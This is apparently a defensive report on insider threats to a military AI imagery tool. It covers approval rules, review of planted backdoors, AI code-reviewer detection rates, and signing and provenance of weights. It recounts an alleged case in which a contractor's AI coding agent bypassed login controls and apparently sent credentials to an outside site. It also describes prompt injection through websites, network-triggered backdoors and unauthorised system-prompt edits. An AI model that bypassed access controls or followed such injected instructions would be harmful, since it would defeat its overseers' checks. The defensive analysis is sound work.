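| **Total** | **40** | | | | | | **0** |

The people who sign and install an update check that it is the approved one, not what it contains. A junior engineer who gets a bad change past one inattentive approver therefore needs no further help, so protection depends heavily on how well the approver reviews the change.

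### Two workers acting together

Two people could also conspire under the new permissions. In the second table, 28 people can edit and seven can approve, which makes 175 pairs in which one person could write a bad change and the other could knowingly approve it.

The Missouri Office of Administration's guideline *CC Separation of Duties* gives the usual argument for the method, which is that malicious collusion between two or more people is much less likely than one person misbehaving alone. Let $r$ be the chance that a given worker would plant a hidden function, say one in 1,000. Before the change, the chance that at least one of the ten would do so was about $10r$, or 1%. If workers turn bad independently of each other, the chance that both members of at least one of the 175 pairs would do so falls to about $175r^2$, or 0.02%.

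But people don't turn bad independently. They recruit friends, share grievances with the colleagues at the next desk, and may both work for the same foreign service. Let $c$ be the chance that the second member of a pair would join in, given that the first is willing. The figure is then at most about

$$175\,r\,c,$$

and if $c$ is one in 20, that comes to 0.9%, almost as high as before. None of the published accounts of Das, Lauffenburger, Lu or Tian mentions an accomplice, which suggests that $c$ is small. On the other hand, a hidden function with a friendly approver is harder to find, so such cases would be less likely to become public.

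myctrl.tools reproduces NIST's advice to consider rotating the approval duty. If the repository picks the approver at random from the seven, a junior engineer with one accomplice gets that person one time in seven. A change that its author withdraws and resubmits should go back to the same approver, or the author could keep trying until the accomplice comes up.

Rotation also works only if all seven can judge the change. If only two people on the team understand post-training, each will always be the other's approver. The programme office could borrow a third specialist from a DoD laboratory for post-training changes, which would take a few days a month.

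### Administrators, shared accounts and emergencies

If the approval tool moves to the security office, staff there can still switch the rule off, but they can't write the code or train the model, so they would need an accomplice to insert a hidden function. Changes to the approval rules should also require two people, and the logs should go to a server that the tool's administrators can't alter. Control AU-9(5) in SP 800-53 requires two people to authorise the movement or deletion of audit records.

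Shared accounts can defeat two-person approval because the software counts accounts rather than people. The first table shows that 15 people used the maintenance account at the base under one password. If an account like that can also approve changes, an engineer can write a change under his own name and approve it under the shared account. Each approver therefore needs a personal account and a physical token, a small device they must touch to approve a change.

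Access that people no longer need causes similar trouble. The Beijing engineer who deleted 89 terabytes used an account that his employer had forgotten to close, and Das kept a lead developer's access after losing the work. NIST has separate controls for people who leave (PS-4) and people who change jobs within the organisation (PS-5). The second group is easier to forget, since a tester who becomes an engineer asks for new permissions but has no reason to give up the old ones.

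Requiring a second person is harder in an emergency. If the tool fails at night during an operation, the analysts can't wait for a second engineer to wake up. NIST tells organisations to consider the risk of such delays where safety requires an immediate response. The contractor could keep one emergency account with its password in a sealed store. Opening the store would alert the programme office at once, and the account would stop working after four hours. The account should only be able to restore the last version that the office accepted. That will fix most sudden faults, and an insider who abuses the account can install only something the office has already tested. For the remaining faults, the office's duty officer can be the second person.

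### Small subcontractors and senior executives

The labelling subcontractor may be too small to separate duties. If it has four employees, one person may label images, check them and send the files. The Missouri Office of Administration guideline allows for this case and calls for compensating controls, such as closer personnel security and more auditing.

The prime contractor can also supply the missing second person by having its own staff relabel a random sample. If 300 of the 60,000 labels are false, a sample of 1,000 will contain about five of them, and the chance that it contains none is $0.995^{1000}$, or less than 1%. But if honest labellers disagree about 2% of images, the sample will also show around 20 other disagreements, and five more won't look odd. So the prime contractor should check whether the disagreements concentrate on one place or one kind of vehicle.

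Executives present the opposite problem, because they have few permissions but a lot of authority. The division head at the imagery contractor has no account on the repository and so appears in neither table. But the team lead and the tester who sign a release may both depend on the division head for their next promotion. A second approval adds less protection when the same executive can dismiss both approvers.

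A written exception procedure helps if requests for exceptions go to someone outside the company. The contract could say that only the programme office may waive an approval, and that the office keeps a list of all waivers. A written request for a waiver also leaves evidence. A deployment key held by the office is a stronger safeguard, because no one at the contractor can order the office to use it.

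### The Accenture allegation

On 29 October 2026, WIRED published an allegation from unnamed sources that a worker for the consulting firm Accenture had connected a personal AI agent to a DoD system for about two months. According to *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026), the worker reportedly gave their own login credentials to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which let it bypass the normal login controls and save code into the system.

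Several intelligence agencies use the system. It runs on NIPRNet, DoD's network for unclassified information, and holds data that DoD restricts but does not classify. WIRED's sources said the agent appears to have sent the worker's credentials, some passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. NIST had already flagged the site because of a flaw that could let attackers steer a coding agent. TechRadar's *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'* reports the credential leak as confirmed, but Constantin and IBTimes UK write only that it appears to have happened.

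Accenture says that an independent investigation found the allegations had no merit, and that the company met all its legal and contractual duties. DoD declined to comment on its networks.

IBTimes UK notes that Accenture did not name the investigators or say whether its denial covers the connection and the transfer of data. There is no public evidence that attackers exploited the website's flaw, or that anyone entered a classified network. WIRED's sources say Accenture should have reported the matter to the government and at first did not, but nobody has publicly established that the reporting clause applied.

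According to The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026), WIRED noted that tools are often tested on NIPRNet before they move to classified networks. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, warned that code could behave normally on the first network and maliciously on the second. Such code would contain a backdoor triggered by the network it runs on.

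### Why an agent enlarges one worker's reach

An AI agent that logs in with a worker's credentials can do whatever the worker can, but faster and at any hour. If each engineer on the imagery tool makes about five changes a week, an agent might draft 50 in a night. It also supplies skills the worker lacks. An administrator who can access the stored weights but doesn't know how to retrain a model could ask an agent to do it, so the administrator's lack of skill no longer makes that access safe.

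An outsider could also direct the worker's AI agent through hostile instructions on a website, gaining the worker's access without recruiting or even meeting them. The log would still show the worker's name, so it would be hard to tell afterwards whether the worker, the agent or the outsider decided on a change. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* therefore recommends that AI companies report how much model-written code enters live systems without human review, and whether their models can raise their own level of access.

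Existing controls partly limit what one worker can change alone. AC-6(8), in FedRAMP's text, forbids specified software to run with more privileges than its user has. This is too loose, because an agent working for an administrator could have full administrator powers and still comply. AC-20 is more useful because it requires an organisation either to set terms for outside systems that handle its information, including personal AI accounts, or to prohibit them.

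The imagery contractor should give each agent its own account, with fewer permissions than the engineer who runs it. The agent may read the repository and propose changes, but not approve them, sign a release or connect to unauthorised websites. The physical tokens help here too, because without them an engineer who has borrowed a colleague's password could have one agent write a change and another approve it, and the records would show two people.

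### What AI developers say about their own staff

The contractor does not control the employees of the company that supplies the imagery tool's model. *Risk Reporting* quotes Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic wrote that sophisticated insiders remain out of scope for ASL-3, one of its security standards, because "defending against such actors requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

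In the passage that *Risk Reporting* cites, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework states that safeguards need to withstand malicious actors inside the company as well as outside it. A customer can't tell from this aim how close OpenAI has come to achieving it. The cited passage from Google DeepMind's framework is about models that undermine human control and doesn't mention employees. Anthropic's statement is the most informative of these because a programme office can learn from it where the protection stops.

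A supplier that publishes nothing may be less secure than Anthropic, so the office should ask every bidder for the kind of count in the tables above. A bidder that can't provide these numbers probably hasn't collected them. *Risk Reporting* recommends that developers tell regulators approximately how many employees and contractors can query an internal model, retrain it or access its weights. It suggests doing so confidentially, because a public description of the defences would help an insider plan around them.

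### Delay and staffing

Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of these measures impose "productivity taxes" and that companies avoid them for that reason. Reviewing each of the imagery team's 150 weekly changes for 15 minutes would take a second person 37.5 hours a week, roughly the time of one full-time engineer out of 40. Waiting for approval delays work more than the review itself. If each approval takes half a day, an engineer can work on something else in the meantime, but five changes that each depend on the previous one will take two and a half days longer.

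Round-the-clock cover is the most expensive part for a small team. If two of the three administrators must always be available, each is on call two weeks out of three. The company will need to hire a fourth or fifth, or rely on the emergency account and the office's duty officer.

Dividing up knowledge has drawbacks too. Banerjee and Aarne suggest splitting the work on data filters between teams so that no insider understands all of it, but concede that this could make the filters worse. Splitting the work also concentrates power in the few people who still know how everything fits together. In a team of 40, that might be one person, whom the company would have to trust more than before.

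Slow controls can also create the danger they are supposed to prevent. Engineers who wait too long for an approval share passwords, keep old permissions just in case, and may hand their credentials to an agent that gets the work done overnight. The contractor should therefore begin with the easiest changes. Barring people from approving their own changes removed seven of the ten people from the first count, and takes only an afternoon. Closing the shared maintenance account is nearly as easy. The extra administrator can wait for next year's budget, as long as the emergency account can't install anything new.

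## Reviewing changes to code, prompts and settings

Two-person approval requires an insider to get each change past a colleague, but the colleague may not be looking for anything malicious. Programmers mostly review one another's work to find mistakes and keep the code easy to maintain. When Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners, most did not immediately mention security as a focus of their reviews.

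A reviewer looking for deliberate concealment has to begin with less trust. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that a security reviewer must determine whether a change opens a way to attack the surrounding system, and that the evidence may be in code the change's author never touched. They treat everything that author controls as untrusted, including comments, documentation and tests. If the author writes in a comment that another file already checks a user's permissions, the reviewer opens that file to confirm it. A passing test is also weak evidence, because the author may have built the same false assumption into it.

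### One change to the imagery tool

Suppose an engineer on the imagery team submits 90 changed lines under the title "Faster loading". The repository picks one of the seven approvers at random, so the engineer can't choose a friend or someone about to go on holiday.

The approver first reads the approved task, which a manager wrote before the work began. The task is to cut the loading time for large pictures from eight seconds to two. The approver then opens the change and asks why each part is needed to speed up loading. Most of the lines make the program read picture files in bigger pieces, which fits the task. The rest install a new version of an image library, delete a test and change one number in a settings file.

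The library is a dependency, meaning outside code that the tool relies on. Updating its version number changes one line but may bring in thousands of lines that nobody on the team has read. The approver checks that the new version comes from the library's official source, looks at what its makers changed, and asks whether faster loading requires the update.

The number in the settings file is the score a picture gets if the model fails to answer within ten seconds. It used to be 100, which put such pictures at the top of the list, as the written requirements specify. The engineer has changed it to 0 and deleted the test that would have failed as a result. Any picture the model can't score in time would now go to the bottom, where no analyst would see it.

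The engineer might say, perhaps correctly, that these pictures were cluttering the top of the list. But nobody asked the engineer to fix that, so the approver refuses the whole change and asks for the loading code by itself. An ordinary reviewer could easily have accepted it, since the code is tidy, pictures load faster and all the remaining tests pass. The approver must also be able to refuse without asking whoever is responsible for the delivery date.

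Changes to the system prompt are short but harder to judge by reading. An instruction such as "Treat farm buildings as low priority" might save analysts time, or it might make them miss a compound that looks like a farm. The approver should run the old and new prompts on the same 2,000 pictures and look at the ones whose rank changed most.

### How well people find planted flaws

In an early controlled experiment, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, 2013) planted vulnerable code in a web application called Anchor CMS and asked developers to find it. According to a later paper reposted by HackerNoon, more recent research has also found that developers can spot certain kinds of flaw, but that their reviews are not very effective overall.

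Developers in such an experiment know that there is something to find, whereas someone approving a routine change has no particular reason to think so. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, a paper from July 2026, describes a study with a more realistic design. Participants had 15 minutes to compare clean and backdoored versions of the files that define two image models, and to say which version of each they preferred. They were then told that a backdoor might be present and had five more minutes to look for it. The study had too few participants to calculate a detection rate, and the paper treats the results as qualitative.

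The contractor could use the same design to test its own reviews. With the programme office's agreement, the contractor's security staff could submit ten harmless planted flaws over a year without warning the approvers and, before the next release, remove any that were approved. If the approvers rejected three of the ten, the best estimate of their detection rate would be 30%. With only ten trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, but most contractors are likely to know even less about their own reviews.

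### How well AI reviewers do

Companies increasingly have AI models review code as well. An early study, *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025), found that the product often missed critical vulnerabilities and mostly commented on minor matters such as style and typing errors.

Newer systems do much better. In *CyberDual*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had AI agents plant exploitable memory errors in real maintenance work on 14 open-source libraries, then gave the results to three AI reviewers. The reviewers caught 85% to 91% of 1,088 working attacks. A catch counted only if the reviewer repaired the code so that the attack no longer worked. Rejecting the change without fixing the flaw did not count.

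That standard is stricter than the contractor needs, since its approver can refuse a change. When OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol missed an attack, it had usually rejected the change and then repaired the wrong lines. It left the code as it was in only 21 cases. A contractor that refused every change GPT-6-Sol objected to would have stopped nearly all the attacks. However, Yang and colleagues didn't measure how many harmless changes the contractor would also have refused.

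*PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) tested six AI review systems with 208 attacks on ten software projects. The systems detected between 42% and 79% of the attacks when each one arrived as a single change. These rates are lower than those in *CyberDual*, but some of the models were smaller or older, and the flaws were of a different kind. Many broke a rule about what a user may do, for instance with a gift card, without crashing the program. A hidden function in the imagery tool would probably be more like these, because a program that ranks one compound too low keeps running normally.

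In one of these attacks, two edits together let someone keep using a stolen login cookie after the owner changed the password. The AI reviewer described both edits correctly but took them for deliberate trade-offs between security and convenience, and raised no objection. A reviewer with access to the approved task could have asked who requested that trade-off.

*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) takes another approach, fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically altered inputs. Its tool, Lily, runs the old and new versions of a program on the same inputs. It raises an alarm if the new version uses a combination of operating-system functions that the old version doesn't use on the same input and that is unusual for the program. In ten-minute runs on 13 changes that contained backdoors, Lily detected the backdoor 90% of the time. It would be useful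 against a hidden network connection in the imagery tool, but would almost certainly miss a line that takes 40 points off a score, because subtraction doesn't use operating-system functions.

| Test | Planted flaws | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, three AI reviewers | 1,088 memory errors | 85–91% | Not measured |
| Wang and colleagues, six AI review systems | 208 attacks, each in one change | 42–79% | Not reported |
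| Chen and colleagues, one AI system with two different models | 63 malicious changes | 43 and 49 blocked | 5 and 4 of 50 harmless changes |
| Kokkonis and colleagues, automated fuzzing | 13 backdoored changes, 20 runs each | 90% of runs | 0.2% of runs |

Yang and colleagues also compared the reviews that caught an attack with those that missed one. Claude Sonnet 5 had tried the code on an input of its own in 73% of the reviews where it caught an attack, but in only 40% of those where it missed one. Running the project's existing tests didn't help, and a clean result may have reassured the reviewer. When the genuine repair included a new test and the attacker left it out, about a third of the attacks got past the two Claude reviewers, compared with 5% or less when the attacker kept the whole test. These are correlations, since a reviewer who is already suspicious will test more. Still, it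 takes the contractor little effort to have approvers read every changed line, try at least one input of their own and ask about any missing test.

Attacks are harder to detect when they are reviewed alongside unrelated changes. When Wang and colleagues showed the AI reviewers an attack in a batch with 24 harmless changes, the detection rate fell to between 16% and 22%. Approvers should therefore refuse changes that mix several tasks, and review each change separately before considering how recent changes fit together.

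### False alarms

The two versions of the system that Chen and colleagues tested blocked 8% and 10% of the harmless changes. At 8%, the imagery team's 150 weekly changes would produce 12 false alarms a week, or more than 600 a year. If one change a year contained a hidden function, the approvers would have to recognise it among those false alarms. The team would probably get fewer false alarms than this, because the harmless changes in the test were repairs to security-sensitive code, which look more suspicious than changes such as adding a button. At Lily's rate of 0.2%, the team would get about 16 false alarms a year.

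People stop reading warnings that are usually wrong. A developer quoted in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) complained that "you get flooded with false positives, and then you miss the real issues". An insider could benefit from this without causing any of the false warnings, since colleagues may dismiss a genuine warning along with the rest.

A review tool can also block a harmful change without identifying what makes it harmful. Chen and colleagues tested CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial tool, on 14 changes that lacked a necessary security check. It blocked nine but identified the missing check in only three. An insider whose change was blocked for a different fault could fix that fault and resubmit the change with the hidden function still in it. The approver should therefore review a resubmitted change from the beginning, not just confirm that the author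 has dealt with the earlier comments.

### Two or three reviewers

If one reviewer finds a planted flaw with probability $p$, and $n$ reviewers work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If each reviewer independently has a $p = 0.3$ chance of catching the flaw, one reviewer misses it 70% of the time, two both miss it 49% of the time, and three all miss it 34% of the time. The third reviewer costs as much as the second but lowers the chance of a miss by about 15 percentage points, compared with 21 for the second.

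Real reviewers do worse than this, because they tend to miss the same things. Colleagues on the imagery team learned the code from the same people, trust the same libraries and believe the same story about why pictures from one valley score badly. Suppose half of all planted flaws are of a kind that each reviewer finds 60% of the time, and the other half rest on an assumption that the whole team shares, so nobody finds them. Each reviewer still finds 30% overall. But the chance that two both miss a flaw is now

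$$\tfrac12 (0.4)^2 + \tfrac12 (1)^2 = 0.58,$$

and for three it is 53%. However many reviewers the team adds, the figure never falls below 50%.

AI reviewers also tend to miss the same attacks. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the three reviewers missed 14.3%, 10.9% and 9.2% of the 1,088 attacks. If their misses had been independent, only one or two attacks would have got past all three, but 28 did. GPT-6-Sol caught 91% of all attacks but only 69% of those that Sonnet 5 missed.

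Yang and colleagues measured the overlap between reviewers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two reviewers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The highest value was 0.69, between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, both from Anthropic, on attacks disguised as a known repair. For attacks spread over a long series of changes, kappa was 0.24 or less for any two of the three reviewers, so even a second model from the same company helped with those attacks.

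The programme office should therefore pay more for a reviewer who thinks differently than for a third member of the same team. Good choices include a specialist on loan from a DoD laboratory and an AI reviewer from a different company than the one whose model helped write the code. An analyst who can't program may also be useful, because they may know relevant facts, such as that the valley is rarely cloudy.

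### Twice as many changes

All these rates depend on how much time reviewers have, and AI coding tools are reducing that time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer asks colleagues to accept.

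Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests each per month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median length of a request rose from 35 lines to 61. The company's total number of requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many requests to handle.

The share of requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and around half were still approved without comment.

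He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, which is some evidence that ordinary quality held up. It is almost no evidence about hidden functions, because developers reverse a change only when they notice something wrong with it. The company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit its engineers' use of it, so He and colleagues regard the effects as an upper bound. In their main estimate, they attribute a 1.46-fold increase per developer to AI use and the rest of the rise to company-wide trends.

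*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI use. For contributors it calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many AI agents at once, the share of changes reviewed by someone else fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source changes written by a person with AI help closed without explicit review. Contributors with little stake in the code got such changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did.

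If the imagery team's output grew as much as that company's, it would make about 313 changes a week. Reviewing each for 15 minutes would take 78 hours a week, the work of two full-time engineers. If the contractor kept to the original 37.5 hours, each change would get about seven minutes. If that lowered each reviewer's chance of finding a flaw from 30% to 20%, three independent reviewers would miss it 51% of the time, compared with 49% for two reviewers before.

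The contractor could divide the review time unevenly. Perhaps 60 of the 313 changes affect scores, prompts, permissions or dependencies. If approvers spent 25 minutes on each of these, they would have about three minutes for each of the rest. An insider would then try to make a harmful change look like one that gets three minutes, so software should sort the changes by the files they modify, not by the author's description. Approvers should also spend the full 25 minutes on a few of the remaining changes, chosen at random. Alternatively, the team could agree not to submit more changes than its approvers have time to read. That would give up some of the speed the company bought the AI tools for, but a limit is easier to enforce than careful reading.

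### xAI's system prompt

More reviewing time doesn't help if an employee can skip the review. In 2025 Elon Musk's AI company xAI twice blamed unauthorised changes for the behaviour of its chatbot Grok. In February, Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Engineering lead Igor Babuschkin said that a rogue employee had instructed Grok to do this, and that xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out, according to *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'*.

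After the second change, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, Grok began to bring up alleged violence against white people in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. In a statement that The Decoder (2025) dates to 16 May, xAI said someone had modified the system prompt without authorisation. IT-Online quotes the company as saying that the change instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had bypassed the existing review process for prompts.

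The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review", and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers. The second promise suggests that employees were already supposed to have changes reviewed, but that the software did not enforce this.

Outsiders could verify only part of this. They had seen Grok's answers and could read the prompts once xAI published them. But Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) points out that xAI did not reveal who had made the change. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* adds that the company did not explain how that person had such extensive access, or why nobody noticed at first. The public could not tell from a file on GitHub whether Grok was running that exact text, or whether the new checks existed.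 The claim that the change was unauthorised also came from xAI, and if a manager had approved it, the change would not have been a hidden function.

If its contract gives it inspection rights, a programme office can try to make an unapproved change to the imagery tool's prompt from an engineer's account and check whether the repository blocks it. The office needs this test because it can't rely on users to report a bad prompt. Grok's users noticed a problem within hours because they saw the strange answers, but a bad prompt in the imagery tool would hide certain pictures from analysts.

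### The trusted contributor to xz Utils

A patient insider can also follow every rule for years, then exploit the trust this earns. The best-known example is the attack on xz Utils, a free set of data-compression programs that many Linux systems use. Yang and colleagues recount that the attacker made honest contributions for years before adding a backdoor, which reached prerelease versions of major Linux distributions in early 2024. The backdoor could have let the attacker into computers through SSH, a standard way to log in remotely.

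Andres Freund, an engineer, found the xz backdoor by chance after noticing that SSH logins were using a lot of processor time and that a memory-checking program was reporting errors. He wrote to a security mailing list on 29 March 2024 that he had first suspected that only the Debian distribution's copy was affected, before realising that the backdoor came from the xz project itself. One part of the backdoor was only in the packages that the project released, so someone who read only the project's repository would not have seen the whole attack.

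The rest was in the repository. Freund traced most of the harmful code to two disguised test files there, according to his message as reposted by Patrakov (2024). Reviewers often accept such files unread, because a damaged sample for testing a compression program is supposed to look like nonsense. On the imagery team, an approver should ask how the author produced any test picture that nobody can explain, and should be able to produce an equivalent one independently.

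Kokkonis and colleagues note that the attackers had also switched off the project's automatic fuzzing, and recommend running such checks as a separate service outside the developers' control. In the imagery contract, turning off a check should need the programme office's approval, even if the engineer requesting it has a good reason.

Years of good work are evidence that a colleague is honest, but weaker evidence than they seem, because a patient attacker would also produce 500 good changes. Honest people can also turn against their employer, as Lu apparently did after many years at Eaton. Yang and colleagues gave every change in their experiment the same author name before the AI reviewers saw it. The contractor could do the same for the first round of review, although in a team of 40 the approver will often guess who wrote a change.

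Trust in a person also affects how much of their work needs reviewing again if they are found to have made an unauthorised change. On the day Freund posted his message, Delalande (2024) pointed out that the same person had been involved in a recent set of proposed changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and hoped these would get extra scrutiny. A senior engineer on the imagery team who makes five changes a week will make about 500 in two years. Reviewing them again at 15 minutes each would take 125 hours, and someone other than the original approvers should do it.

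## Tracing code, training data and weights to the fielded system

Suppose the imagery team's approvers read every line of the September update and rightly accept it. Before the update reaches the analysts, a build server turns the code into a program, a training run turns 60,000 labelled images into weights, and an administrator copies both to a military network. Somebody could substitute other material at any of these steps, and every approval on record would still be genuine. The programme office therefore needs provenance, a verifiable record of where code, data or weights came from and who changed them, up to and including the copy at the base.

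### An old problem with compilers

Paul Karger and Roger Schell raised this problem in 1974, when they evaluated the security of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force. According to Multicians, a website about the system's history, their report mentioned in a few lines that someone could hide a backdoor in the compiler, the program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) wrote that Multics was more secure than other systems of its time. They considered their subversion of its protection with malicious software much more important than the particular flaws they had found.

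A decade after the evaluation, Thompson described in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) planting such a backdoor in a compiler for Unix, the operating system he helped create. He changed the compiler so that whenever it translated the login program, it made that program accept a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this change, so he added a second one that reinserted both whenever the compiler translated its own source. He could then delete both changes from the source code, and every later copy of the compiler would still contain them, although nobody could find them by reading the source.

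Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code makes untrusted software safe. He credited the idea to an Air Force document on Multics that he could no longer identify, and readers' notes on an online copy of his lecture identify it as the 1974 evaluation. Multicians reports that nobody discovered a backdoor in the later version of Multics, but this is weak evidence that none existed if people searched mainly in the source code.

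A training run resembles a compiler because it turns labels people can read into weights they can't. Even a perfect review of the labels is useless if the training run used different labels.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function $H$ turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length. The common function SHA-256 produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. If one weight among billions changes, the whole hash changes. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, since guessing would take around $2^{256}$ attempts. So if $m$ is the file that the tester examined and $m'$ is the file at the base,

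$$H(m) = H(m') \quad\text{means, for all practical purposes,}\quad m = m'.$$

The tester can compare a 64-character hash instead of 14 gigabytes of weights. But a hash in a text file next to the weights doesn't protect against someone who can edit both, so the contractor also needs a digital signature. The signer uses a private key, such as the contractor's deployment key, to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made from that hash with the private key, but can't use the public key to produce a new signature.

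A model usually consists of several files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that a signing tool first writes a manifest, a list of each file's location and hash. The contractor then signs the manifest, and any later change to a listed file shows up as a mismatch. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool for this in April 2025 that handles models of any size and format.

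Anyone checking a signature must also know whose signature to expect. If the base's computers accepted any valid signature, a worker could sign a swapped model with a personal key. In the examples in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the user enters the claimed signer's identity and the online service that confirms it. The signing tool also works with ordinary pairs of public and private keys, according to OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind it. The imagery contractor would probably choose key pairs, because an online identity service is awkward to use from a closed military network.

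OpenSSF also points out that the team that trains a model is usually not the team that deploys it. For the imagery tool, the weights pass from the supplier to the prime contractor and then to the base. Each recipient should check the previous signature before using the files. Otherwise the contractor might sign a model that somebody had swapped before it arrived.

### Isolated and repeated builds

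Signing a program doesn't help if the build server has already added something to it. An isolated build starts on a clean machine, reads only the approved source code and listed components, and has no other network access. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a public specification, grades how far a producer has moved towards such builds. Its *Build* track has four levels, which would look like this for the imagery tool.

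| Level | Requirement | Main problem it addresses | In the imagery tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None | An engineer builds the release on a laptop |
| L1 | A record of how the build took place | Mistakes and poor documentation | The laptop build comes with a record, which the engineer could edit |
| L2 | A hosted build platform that signs the record | Tampering after the build | Anyone who swaps the finished program lacks a matching signed record |
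| L3 | A hardened build platform | Tampering during the build | An engineer's build can't reach the signing key or interfere with other builds |

The contract should ask for SLSA Build Level 3 (L3), because an insider at the contractor may be able to interfere with a build while it is running. Even at L3, the server will include a harmful line of code that an approver missed. Version 1.2 of SLSA has a separate track for source code, which the contractor can use to document the history of each change before the build.

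A reproducible build provides a stronger check, because nobody has to trust the contractor's server. A DoD laboratory builds the program on its own computers from the same source code, build settings and components, then compares the hashes. If they match, the contractor's server added nothing that the laboratory's server didn't also add. Many programs fail this test for innocent reasons. For example, if the build writes the current time into the program, every build will have a different hash. The team has to remove such differences first, because otherwise the laboratory needs much more work to tell a timestamp from a tampered instruction.

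Somebody who rebuilt the xz packages from the project's repository and investigated every difference from the released packages could have found the part of the backdoor that was only in the released ones. The comparison would not have revealed the disguised test files, because they were in the repository too.

The laboratory may also be using the same altered compiler as the contractor, in which case it would reproduce the same backdoor. The notes on Thompson's lecture mention a published countermeasure that uses a second, unrelated compiler. The laboratory uses this second compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source code, then uses the resulting compiler to compile that source code again. If the suspect compiler is unaltered and its builds are reproducible, compiling its own source code will produce a file identical to the one from the laboratory's second step. This is too much work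 for one imagery tool, but DoD could do it once for a compiler that hundreds of programmes use.

### Component inventories

The program also contains outside code, such as the image library that the engineer updated under the title "Faster loading". A component inventory lists each outside component with its version and maker. The inventory is most useful after somebody finds a problem in a component. If version 4.2 of the library turns out to contain a backdoor, the office can look up within minutes which releases include that version, instead of relying on what 40 people remember.

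For AI systems, the inventory should also include the supplier's model, the datasets and the system prompt. The two common inventory formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can record a model's origins. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, objects that neither format provides cryptographic verification. The draft promotes an alternative to both formats, and its objection is a little too strong, because both can record a component's hash. But the hash helps only if someone compares it with the actual file. Without that check, an insider can swap the model the analysts are running while the inventory still lists the supplier's version.

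The contractor should therefore generate the inventory during the build, include a hash for every component, and sign it with the release. The tester can then hash the delivered files and compare the results with the inventory.

### From the approved dataset to the base

For the September update, the record starts in the repository, where the approved source code and system prompt have a hash. The labelled images have a separate manifest. C2PA, a group that sets standards for tracing media files, recommends in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* protecting a multi-file dataset with one top-level record that includes each file. The person who accepts the imagery tool's dataset signs the manifest, which lists 60,000 images and their labels. If somebody later changes a single label, the hash no longer matches.

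The contractor checks the supplier's signature on the model. The training system then reads the starting weights, the dataset and the approved settings, and confirms their hashes before training begins. When training finishes, the system connects the new weights to the data by writing a signed record that contains all of those hashes and the hash of the new weights. A talk at SciPy (2025), a conference on scientific programming, proposed covering models, datasets and related files in a single manifest. That would show which files belong together, but a signed record from the training system would still be needed to confirm that it used them.

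The tester's report should state the hash of the weights tested, because a name like "the September model" could refer to several files. The office compares that hash with the one in the training record and signs the release. The computers at the base verify the signatures during installation, then compute the hash again every night and send it to the office.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) similarly aims for tamper-proof records of a model's metadata, the information about how it was made. If the contractor keeps its training records in a spreadsheet, whoever swaps the model can cover it up by changing a cell. The records therefore need the same write-once storage as the datasets. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend keeping several copies of datasets in different places. The contractor should do the same with the records, and the office should hold one of the copies.

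### What a swapped model looks like

Suppose someone swaps the approved model for an altered one. The hash of the approved weights starts with 7c41, and the hash of the altered weights starts with e90b. The table gives the first four characters of each hash.

| Record of the weights | No swap | Swapped at the base | Swapped before signing | Swapped before testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training system, 1 September | 7c41 | 7c41 | 7c41 | 7c41 |
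| Test report, 8 September | 7c41 | 7c41 | 7c41 | e90b |
| Signed release, 22 September | 7c41 | 7c41 | e90b | e90b |
| Nightly check at the base, 6 October | 7c41 | e90b | e90b | e90b |

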